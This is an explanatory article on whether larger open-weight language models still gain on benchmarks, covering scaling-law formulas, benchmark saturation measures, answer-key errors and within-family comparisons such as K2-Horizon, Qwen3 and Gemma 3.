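# Do larger open language models stop gaining on benchmarks, and does pretraining set their ceiling?

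## Parameters, training stages and benchmarks

An open-weight language model, or open model, is an AI system for reading and writing text whose developer lets anyone download its parameters, the numerical values it learned in training. The developer may not disclose the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Developers compare their models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, and for years they raised their scores largely by training bigger models on more text. It is now disputed whether bigger models still gain enough to justify their cost, and whether the first and most expensive stage of training limits what cheaper later training can achieve.

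Both disputes matter to developers, who can seek a higher score by pretraining a larger model, pretraining a model of the same size better, or training an existing model further. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, pretrained a larger model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and which the company describes as the first open model in the three-trillion class. For three of the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence copied the depth and width of Alibaba's Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The team put much of its effort into the training text, where it reports that new and varied data brought the largest gains. Mistral, a French company, raised the coding and cyber-defence scores of its one-trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 with three weeks of extra training, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral releases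 open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Developers can also train another company's model further, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers such training for every parameter in the DeepSeek-V4 family.

Pretraining for the largest K2-Horizon model used 15.1 trillion tokens, while its final round of fine-tuning used 330 billion, about 2% as many.

### Counting parameters

A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far, and its parameters are the numbers it uses in that computation. The larger K2-Horizon models compute a probability for each of 250,624 tokens at every step.

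A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the large feed-forward block in most layers with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The K2-Horizon flagship has 192 experts in each of these layers. Its router picks eight, and one further expert always runs. The model is named 375B-A23B because it has about 375 billion parameters in total, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. The total determines how much memory the model takes up, and the active count determines how much arithmetic it does per token.

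Parameters that are inactive for most tokens still improve a model. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) compares a dense model of 1.3 billion parameters with a mixture-of-experts model that has as many active parameters and 6.9 billion in total. Both trained on the same four trillion tokens, and the sparse model matched the dense model's accuracy after about an eighth of them. In a similar comparison at a larger scale, the K2 Team's sparse 36B-A4B model had one-seventh of the active parameters of its dense 32B model and scored 79.5% on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, against 80.3% for the dense model. This second comparison isolates the effect of sparsity less well, because the sparse model also had a new attention design.

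A model's size also doesn't show how much computation went into it. A common estimate puts pretraining at six arithmetic operations (FLOPs) per active parameter per token. By that estimate, pretraining the dense 32B model on 21.9 trillion tokens took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and pretraining the 375B flagship took about half as many, 2.1 × 10²⁴.

Open models released in 2026 span four orders of magnitude in parameter count. The smallest, Liquid AI's LFM 2.5, has 230 million parameters, according to the newsletter TLDR AI (2026). Instella-MoE has 16 billion in total and 2.8 billion active, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). The K2 Team compared its flagship with models including Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters in total, GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion, and Inkling, which has 975 billion. Each has between 40 and 55 billion active. Kimi K3 is the largest.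 *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts its active count at 104 billion and the public release of its weights at 26 July 2026. K3 activates 16 of its 896 experts, compared with two of eight in Mixtral, which *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) treats as a milestone for open mixture-of-experts models.

Kimi has not published how many tokens it trained K3 on, as Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* points out. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate K3's pretraining FLOPs or separate the effect of its size from that of its data.

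### From raw text to a released model

The K2 Team published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training) for its whole model family, so a reader can follow the flagship model's training from start to finish.

For pretraining, the first stage, the team assembled web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual text, including about 10 trillion tokens generated by other models. The training program gives the model a passage, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more likely. The pretraining loss is the average error on text held back from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting model a base model.

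Mid-training came next, on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) finds a similar stage in several recent coding models and explains that it is needed because pretraining text contains almost no examples of a model carrying out a long task with tools. Mid-training still trains the model to predict the next token, which is a reason to count it as pretraining. But the K2 Team's material for this stage already included instructions and conversations, and the team warns that this gives its checkpoints an advantage over ordinary base models. The flagship's score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, rose from 70.7% after the first of four mid-training stages to 84.9% after the last, so a score for "the base model" depends on which checkpoint was tested.

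Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with good responses. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes these datasets as high-quality and smaller than the pretraining corpus. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) says they train the model to follow requests, produce a final answer, call tools and keep up a conversation. Some of these skills affect benchmark scores directly, because a model gets no credit for an answer it has learned but doesn't state in a readable form.

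In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers call the rewards verifiable when a program can check the result, as in mathematics or code. The K2 Team trained five copies of its flagship this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, and then merged their parameters into one model. Many developers fine-tune on examples before reinforcement learning, but the K2 Team did so afterwards, to repair the merged model's remaining weaknesses.

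Distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, can happen at any stage. The K2 Team had two other developers' models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, write solutions to mathematics problems, and included about 1.2 trillion tokens of those solutions in its pretraining data. For fine-tuning, it drew on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a method in which the stronger model instead corrects text that the student model has written, so the student trains on the kind of text it produces itself. The K2 Team used a version of this method to finish training its 0.9B model. A small model's score can therefore depend partly on another company's pretraining.

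After a model is released, users can still get better answers by letting it write out more reasoning before answering. This is called test-time computation, and many models offer it as an effort setting. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested twelve models on Japanese financial exams at their lowest and highest settings. At the highest setting, Kimi K3 scored 79.9% using about 17,000 tokens per question, while Qwen3.8 Flash scored only 62.5% even though it used about 43,000.

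### What the benchmarks ask

Five tests recur in the debate over model size. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many of them from practice material for university and professional exams. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten options per question and more need for reasoning. GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a quick web search. Most developers report results on its hardest 198 questions, called Diamond. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, and GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. In both MATH and GSM8K, the model must produce its own answer instead of choosing from options.

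An invented question in the style of MMLU is "Which enzyme unwinds the DNA double helix during replication? (A) ligase, (B) helicase, (C) amylase, (D) lipase." The model has to know the answer (B), and long deliberation helps little. An invented question in the style of GSM8K is "A bakery sells rolls in bags of six. It sells 14 bags on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. How many rolls does it sell in the two days?" The question contains all the facts, and the model has to work through three steps to reach 126. Most real tests require both knowledge and multi-step reasoning, though not equally. Sugiura and colleagues traced most errors on their exams to missing knowledge and few to calculation. When they gave the models a terminal and web access, the best closed model's lead over the best open one shrank from 12 percentage points to about 4.

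A model that guesses on multiple-choice questions scores 25% on average with four options and 10% with ten. *Exploring the Expertise of Large Language Models in Materials Science* (2025) also calculates the spread. With *n* questions and a chance *p* of guessing each correctly, the expected number of correct answers is *np*, with a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). For 283 four-option questions, that gives about 71 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 7. When the model has to produce a number, it scores close to zero by guessing.

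If *s* is a model's score and *g* is the guessing rate, (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*) is the share of the range between guessing and a perfect score that the model has covered. The smallest K2-Horizon model scored 27.8% on GPQA Diamond, so it covered less than 4% of that range.

| K2-Horizon model, after mid-training | Pretraining tokens | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
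| 0.9B | 5.0T | 44.4 | 40.3 | 27.8 | 53.1 |
| 3.7B | 21.9T | 80.7 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 92.3 |
| 7B | 21.9T | 83.3 | 75.7 | 73.9 | 95.1 |
| 32B | 21.9T | 88.1 | 80.3 | 83.7 | 95.8 |
| 375B-A23B | 15.1T | 89.5 | 82.6 | 84.9 | 95.1 |

A model that scores at chance may still know some of the answers. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined Chinchilla, an older family of models from DeepMind. The 7-billion-parameter version beat chance on MMLU only when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers instead of the letters A to D. The format also affects models that score well above chance. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024), every model lost accuracy when the researchers shuffled the options.

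### Three meanings of levelling off

People who say that models have "hit a wall" may mean that a test has no room left for higher scores, that adding parameters helps less than it used to, or that pretraining has stopped improving. Each claim can be true while the others are false.

The 7B, 32B and 375B models in the table all score between 95% and 96% on GSM8K, which leaves little room for improvement. This is called benchmark saturation. The models still differ in ability, since their released versions scored 19.5%, 25.2% and 32.0%, respectively, on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions.

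Returns to parameters diminish when each tenfold increase in size adds fewer points than the last. The 3.7B, 7B and 32B models suit this calculation because they share a training corpus and recipe. On MMLU-Pro, the gain per tenfold increase falls from about 10 points between 3.7B and 7B to about 7 between 7B and 32B, so scores are still rising, but more slowly. On GPQA Diamond, the gain instead rises from about 2 points to about 15 over the same intervals. Three models are too few to establish either pattern, and 3.7B and 7B are so close in size that a single point of noise in a score changes the calculated gain between them by nearly 4 points. Still, the difference between the two tests is a reason to name the benchmark when reporting a return to size.

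The claim that pretraining has stopped improving is about recipes over time. Supporting it would require evidence that newer base models are no better than older ones of equal size or equal training compute. Kimi claims instead that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, K2, due to combined changes in architecture, training and data. This is a developer's figure for its own product, but it is the right kind of evidence, and it could hold even if each added parameter now brings a smaller gain.

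Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew part of this distinction in a remark that Willison (2024) quoted. Clark accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but he denied that scaling had stopped, because developers could now also use computation at test time. The reply is fair, but it does not settle whether pretraining recipes were still improving.

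### Contribution and ceiling

Two claims about the base model are also easily confused. The claim that the base model contributes most of the score compares one model's scores before and after post-training. Saying that the base model sets a limit is a claim about every model that developers could make from it. The ceiling, in this sense, is the best score that known post-training methods can obtain from that base.

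Post-training raised the K2-Horizon flagship's score much more on one test than on another. On GPQA Diamond, the model scored 84.9% before post-training and 87.3% on release, under slightly different test conditions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model has to complete tasks in a live computer terminal, it went from 37.8% to 70.2%. Neither result shows where the model's ceiling is. Its ceiling on Terminal-Bench 2.1 could be higher than 70.2%, and the small gain on GPQA Diamond may reflect what the team chose to train for.

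To show that pretraining sets a ceiling, researchers would need to apply several good methods to one base model, increase the effort until the scores stop rising, and then get higher scores from a stronger base model with the same methods. One failed method is weak evidence, because a problem with the method can look like a limit of the base model. When the K2 Team applied its mathematics recipe for reinforcement learning to the 0.9B model, the model's answers lost their variety and training broke down. The team then alternated mathematics with coding, and released the model trained that way.

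Distillation further complicates the definition of a ceiling. A base model trained on a stronger model's answers receives information that its own pretraining didn't supply, so its ceiling may be higher than if it learned only from its own attempts.

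## How a falling training loss turns into a flattening score

Developers pretrain a language model to lower its loss, but they compare finished models by benchmark score. One curve relates a model's size to its loss, and another relates its loss to its score. Both flatten, for different reasons, and the score alone doesn't show which curve made it level off.

### The loss formula

The best-known formula for the curve from size to loss comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to their final losses:

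*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other letters on the right are constants estimated from the training runs. The loss, *L*, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

*E* is the loss even a perfect predictor would have, because several words could follow "She opened the" and no amount of training reveals which one the writer chose. The size term, *A*/*N*ᵃ, is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. This loss would remain even if training were perfect. The data term, *B*/*D*ᵇ, is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

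With the published constants, *A* = 406.4 and *a* = 0.34, the size term is about 0.183 at 7 billion parameters, 0.083 at 70 billion and 0.038 at 700 billion. Each tenfold increase in parameters cuts the term by about 54%, but the absolute reduction shrinks from 0.099 to 0.045. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters raises the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 10%, and going from 70 to 700 billion raises it by about 5%.

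Adding parameters does not reduce the data term, which is about 0.163 for any model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the published values *B* = 410.7 and *b* = 0.28. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its size term was 0.052 and its data term 0.251. DeepMind's Chinchilla used about the same training compute but had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its terms were 0.083 and 0.163. Chinchilla's two terms add up to a loss about 0.25 above *E*, compared with 0.30 for Gopher, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points higher than Gopher. If a developer adds parameters without adding data and the gains disappoint, the cause may be too little data.

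### How far to trust the constants

These constants come from older training runs and are only illustrative. The largest model in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, so the figures for 70 and 700 billion are extrapolations. None of the runs used more than 500 billion tokens, and K2-Horizon's 7B model trained on over 40 times that many. The constants also depend on the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens.

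Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later found errors in the fit itself. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, they recovered 245 of the data points from the position and colour of dots in one of the original figures, then refitted the formula to 240 of them. They traced the errors to rounded constants and an optimisation program that had stopped too early. Their values are *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482 and *a* = 0.348, which barely change the size term, now 0.182, 0.081 and 0.037 at the same three sizes. But *E* rises by about 0.12 from the original 1.69, and the data term at 1.4 trillion tokens falls from 0.163 to 0.075. The correction to *E* alone is larger than the predicted gain from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The formula is therefore a fair guide to how quickly the returns to size shrink, but a poor guide to how close any model is to the limit.

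*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the constants to a different body of web text and got about 0.353 for both exponents. At 70 billion parameters, this fit gives a size term of 0.078, again close to the original.

The formula became famous for the advice to increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. Later studies support this advice, but the exponent that governs the split is less certain than first published. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-estimated the exponent and found a confidence interval more than forty times as wide as the published one, centred on the same value of about 0.5. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found discrepancies in the reported model sizes (one model listed at 106 million parameters has 99 million by the standard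 parameter-counting formula), but they did not change the advice.

Even a correct fitting procedure can leave the forecast uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted four published series of training runs with the standard method, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of training compute in each series. Estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between equally good fits. A more thorough search usually narrows the range, but they also built an artificial example in which two fits within 1% of the best possible one gave estimates that differed 75-fold.

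Other researchers can seldom check such forecasts. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most leave out details needed to reproduce their fits. Tuning also matters, especially for the small models that forecasts are based on. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found no regular curve when it tried only four combinations of training settings at each model size, and needed 256 combinations to get an accurate one.

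### From loss to score

A benchmark score can't fall far below the guessing rate or rise above the test's maximum. Between those limits, researchers often describe it with an S-shaped curve:

score = *g* + (*m* − *g*) × 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *g* is the guessing rate, *m* is the highest attainable score, and *z* is the model's underlying ability on the test. The fraction at the end is the logistic function, which is close to 0 when *z* is very negative, one half when *z* is 0, and close to 1 when *z* is large.

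In an invented example, a four-choice test has a guessing rate of 25% and a maximum score of 95%, and each tenfold increase in model size adds 1.5 to *z*.

| Relative size | *z* | Score | Share of the attainable range still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 38% | 82% |
| 10 | 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 82% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 92% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 94% | 1% |

The first two tenfold increases in size add about 22 points each, and the last adds less than 3. Yet each increase improves *z* by the same 1.5 and multiplies the odds, the ratio of the range covered to the range still missing, by about 4.5. Someone who saw only the last two scores might conclude that size had stopped helping. The same problem occurs with small models. A model a tenth the size of the smallest one in the table would score 28%, and one a hundredth the size would score 26%. Those two would look equally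 weak, although their *z* values also differ by 1.5.

The example assumes that *z* rises steadily with the logarithm of size. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fits a curve of this kind, with a maximum that can lie below 100%, to the scores of several model families. Other forecasters first predict a loss and then convert it into a score, which can produce a second flattening. Suppose that *z* rises in proportion to the fall in the size term of the loss, starting from the model that scores 60%. If the next tenfold increase in size again adds 1.5 to *z*, the one after it adds only 0.69 and the one after that 0.31. The score goes from 60% to 82%, 88% and 90%, and adding more parameters never raises it above 91%, even though the maximum possible on the test is 95%. Here the developer really is running out of returns to size and would need more or better data.

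Both versions rise from 60% to 82% and diverge only after that, near the maximum score, where a few points of noise can hide the difference. A harder test on which the same models score around 50% would distinguish the two versions much better.

### Wrong answers in the key

The maximum score is below 100% if the test's answer key contains mistakes. Suppose the key marks the wrong option as correct for 5% of the questions on a four-choice test. A model that knows every true answer then scores 95%. A model that guesses still scores 25%, because one of the four options is still marked as correct.

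It also shrinks the measured gain from any improvement. If a model knows the true answer to a share *q* of the questions, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three false options, its expected score is 0.95*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*)/3. Raising *q* from 90% to 100% then lifts the score from 85.7% to 95%, a gain of 9.3 points instead of 10. Ambiguous questions have a similar effect. If two options are equally defensible and the key lists only one, even an expert can expect only half the marks on those questions.

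A model can exceed this maximum only by giving wrong answers that the key marks as correct. It might have learned the same misconception as the person who wrote the question, or the test and its answer key might have been in its training data. Once scores approach the maximum, a further gain can be a sign of these problems rather than of greater ability.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) notes that several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions, and offers a version of its forecasting formula that caps the score below 100%. Similarly, OpenAI reported that many of the tasks models often failed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, had automatic checks that rejected working solutions.

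Scores alone rarely show the highest score a test allows. The three largest K2-Horizon models all score just above 95% on GSM8K. They may have reached the maximum because about 4% of the questions are faulty, or the questions may all be sound and the models may still make a few mistakes. To find out which, someone has to read the questions the models got wrong.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

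In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest that the test appears to allow. If the top models are tied at a low score, they call this stagnation, because a new kind of model might still pull ahead.

Their index is e^(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index equals 1 for a perfect tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, they calculate the standard error as though a test of *n* questions had only √*n*.

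That adjustment has a large effect. On a test of 10,000 questions where the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, the calculation uses 100 questions. The standard error is about 3.4 points, *R* is 0.6 and the index is 0.70, just enough to count as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions, the gap would be six standard errors and the index practically zero.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Switching to the full number of questions hardly changed the benchmarks' order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation band (out of five), so the ranking is more robust than the count. The index also takes the best observed score as the test's ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation by itself.

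Age and test length were the most consistent predictors in a regression that included all the factors. However, the trend with age was not statistically significant by itself: 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. Longer tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and a larger *R*.

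Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Tests with hidden questions were about as saturated as public ones, although there were only four of them. Tests with free-form answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice tests, and those built from templates did not differ significantly from the rest. Multilingual tests were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age. The 40 benchmarks with documented flaws, such as wrong answers and leaked or ambiguous questions, were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also older, so the flaws may not be the cause.

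The count also depends on the definition. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) counted a benchmark as saturated once any model reached 80% accuracy. Of 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, 27 had reached that mark. Of the other 25, 23 dated from 2024 or 2025. An 80% threshold is easy to apply, but it is too low for some purposes. In the invented test above, the benchmark would count as saturated once a model scored 82%, even though the next tenfold increase in size would add another 9 points.

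### Whether loss predicts scores

All of this assumes that scores change predictably with loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

They also found that the relationship depended on the text used to measure loss. To compare models trained on different data, developers have to measure loss on a common text, and the choice of text can reverse the result. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama collection scored higher at a given loss than models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models scored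 higher. Even when two studies used the same training and measurement text, CommonsenseQA scores rose steadily in one and fluctuated in the other, perhaps because the studies set up the test differently.

The 39% figure depends on a narrow definition of "predictable", however. A task had to follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and Lourie and colleagues classed sudden S-shaped rises as irregular. A test on which small models score at chance and larger ones improve would fail this criterion even if it followed the logistic curve exactly. Scores on such a test are still hard to predict for a developer who has trained only the small models and can't tell where the rise will begin.

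One reply is that averaging over many tasks reduces the irregularities. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes such averages as following smooth curves while individual tasks improve, level off or get worse. The averages are useful for tracking general ability, but of little use to someone who cares about one particular test.

Another approach is to replace right-or-wrong marking with a finer measure. Suppose successive models give the correct option a probability of 10%, 20% and 30%, while a wrong option stays at 35%. All three models get the question wrong, so accuracy doesn't improve, even though the probability of the correct answer has tripled. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) applies this idea to difficult science and programming tests by scoring models on the probabilities they give to expert-written solutions. Those scores can rank models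 on tasks left out of the analysis. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge in a later paper that finer measures don't remove every irregularity.

Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from training compute, without using loss. They trained 130 models of up to 17 billion parameters and found that, after correcting for guessing, the negative logarithm of accuracy fell by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute. This relationship also produces an S-shaped curve. On twelve benchmarks, it predicted the scores of larger models with an average error of 2 points, rising to 5.6 on GSM8K. The conditions were favourable, since the larger models used at most 6.7 times as much compute as those in the fit, the ratio of tokens to parameters was fixed, and they excluded any run that scored less than 5 points above guessing. Their result is largely compatible with the 39% and shows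 what a developer has to hold constant to do better.

Forecasting is harder when small models score near zero, so van Adrichem and colleagues made the test easier. They showed each model varying amounts of a worked solution and fitted a single curve to scores across all model sizes and amounts of help. On GSM8K, a series of base models called Delphi scored near zero without hints until training compute reached 10²² FLOPs. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%. In a variant of the method, a stronger model influenced the choice of each word. Using this variant, the researchers fitted the curve to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs and predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs to within 3 points of its actual score, 25.9%. A standard forecast from the same models was 13 points too low.

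Across all the model families and tests in the main comparison, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. Ordinary forecasts usually do better than the 21-point error implies, because the cases were chosen so that some models scored zero and others didn't. Developers also need forecasts most in such cases, and the success of the hinted forecasts suggests that the small models were improving all along, but too little for the test to detect.

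Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer, as long as they were trained on the same data. The 3.7B, 7B and 32B K2-Horizon models were trained on the same data. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 come from different developers and were trained on different data, so a lower loss for one of them would not establish that it should score higher.

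## How scores change with size inside one model family

The clearest evidence on size comes from models that one developer trained in the same generation. They usually share a tokenizer, most of their training text and a post-training recipe, and the developer tests them all the same way. If a 32B model beats an 8B model from the same family, size is the most likely reason, though it is rarely the only difference.

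Models in the same family can differ in the amount of training text as well as in size. Google DeepMind trained the 27B Gemma 3 model on 14 trillion tokens, the 12B on 12 trillion, the 4B on 4 trillion and the 1B on 2 trillion, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The largest model therefore has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but used about 190 times as much training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3 family is better for studying the effect of size, since the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the same 36 trillion tokens for every model.

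Distillation can let smaller models outscore larger ones. *Ministral 3* (2026) compares Mistral's base models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters with the 24B model they were distilled from. On MMLU, scores rise with size: 70.7%, 76.1%, 79.4% and 81.0%. On MATH, all three smaller models outscore the 24B model, with 60.1%, 62.6% and 67.6% against its 55.8%. Plotted against size, the MATH scores would drop sharply at 24B, but size is not the cause.

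The parameter count can be ambiguous. The smallest Gemma 4 model has 5 billion parameters, but the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) calls only 2.3 billion of them "effective", because much of the rest is extra embedding tables. MMLU-Pro rises from 60.0% for this model to 85.2% for the 31B model. That is 22 points per tenfold increase in effective parameters, or 32 per tenfold increase in total parameters.

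### Reasoning problems that no model has seen

Public test questions can leak into training data, and larger models may remember more of them. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a program to generate new problems for each evaluation. The program picks random settings, such as which cells of a Sudoku grid to leave empty, from more than 10¹⁵ possibilities per task, then computes every correct answer. A model may have trained on other Sudoku puzzles, but it can't have memorised the specific grid it is tested on. The 44 tasks range from arithmetic and counting (easy) through number sequences (medium) to Sudoku, graph colouring and the Tower of Hanoi (hard).

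The researchers gave open models 1,000 problems per task variation. Qwen2.5, the generation before Qwen3, has the widest range of sizes among the families they tested. The last four columns below show each gain per tenfold increase in size, first in percentage points and then in log-odds.

| Qwen2.5 on BeyondBench | 0.5B | 7B | 72B | Points, 0.5B–7B | Points, 7B–72B | Log-odds, 0.5B–7B | Log-odds, 7B–72B |
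|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 21.56 | 61.62 | 80.52 | 35 | 19 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 5.48 | 30.32 | 46.18 | 22 | 16 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Hard | 1.21 | 16.42 | 33.37 | 13 | 17 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Overall | 9.42 | 36.12 | 53.36 | 23 | 17 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

From 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, a 14-fold increase (1.15 tenfold increases), the overall score rises 26.7 points, or about 23 points per tenfold increase. From 7 to 72 billion (1.01 tenfold increases), it rises 17.2 points, or about 17 per tenfold increase.

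Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong answers. They equal *z* in the S-shaped curve if the guessing rate is zero and the maximum is 100%. On this scale, the overall scores are −2.26, −0.57 and 0.13, and the gain per tenfold increase in model size falls from 1.48 to 0.70. The slowdown is sharper in log-odds than in points. If the first rate had continued, the 72B model would have scored about 72% instead of 53%. The test's upper limit can't explain the shortfall, because scores around 50% lie on the steepest part of the curve.

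Srivastava and colleagues call the pattern "performance saturation", which is the wrong term for it. The 72B model still gets nearly half the problems wrong, and OpenAI's closed o3 model scored 80%, so there is plenty of room above it. "Levelling off" fits better, and even that applies to the range as a whole more than to its upper half. From 7B to 14B, 14B to 32B and 32B to 72B, the gains work out at 17, 19 and 15 points per tenfold increase, which is close to constant. On the hard problems, the gain in points actually grows with size. (The hard suite's first log-odds figure means little, since the 0.5B model's score of 1.21% has a standard deviation of 1.5 points.)

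Qwen3 seems to level off more abruptly. It scored 28.2% at 0.6B, 58.6% at 4B, 66.3% at 14B and 68.1% at 32B, and the researchers call the last gain of 1.8 points a sign of diminishing returns. But from 14B to 32B, the score rose 7 points on medium problems and fell 2 on easy ones. The 32B model put its answers to the easy problems in the required format 93% of the time, against 99% for the 14B model, so formatting may account for some of the plateau. The models also used different amounts of computation per answer, with the 0.6B model writing about 7,900 tokens per problem and the 32B model about 4,600.

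Meta's Llama 3.1, which has dense models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, was often used to compare model sizes in 2024 but is now mainly of historical interest. BeyondBench covers only the 8 and 70 billion models, which scored 24.2% and 43.3%, a gain of about 20 points per tenfold increase in parameters. The later Llama 3.3, also with 70 billion parameters, scored 49.5%.

### Knowledge and reasoning in base models

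The BeyondBench scores come from post-trained models, so they mix the effects of pretraining and post-training. The table instead uses developers' reported scores for base models, which have not been post-trained. MMLU and SuperGPQA (a harder test of graduate-level subjects) mainly measure knowledge, while GSM8K and MATH mainly measure reasoning. The Qwen team tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 with the same procedure. The last two rows come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek used its own procedure, so the scores in those rows are comparable only with each other.

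| Base model | Training tokens | MMLU | SuperGPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 36T | 52.8 | 15.0 | 59.6 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36T | 62.6 | 20.9 | 75.4 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36T | 73.0 | 28.4 | 87.8 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36T | 76.9 | 31.6 | 89.8 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 36T | 81.1 | 34.3 | 92.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 36T | 83.6 | 39.8 | 93.4 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 36T | 87.8 | 44.1 | 94.4 | 71.8 |
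| Gemma 3 1B | 2T | 26.3 | 7.2 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4T | 59.5 | 17.7 | 44.0 | 26.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12T | 73.9 | 24.6 | 78.0 | 44.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14T | 78.7 | 29.9 | 81.2 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 284B-A13B | 32T | 88.7 | 46.5 | 90.8 | 57.4 |
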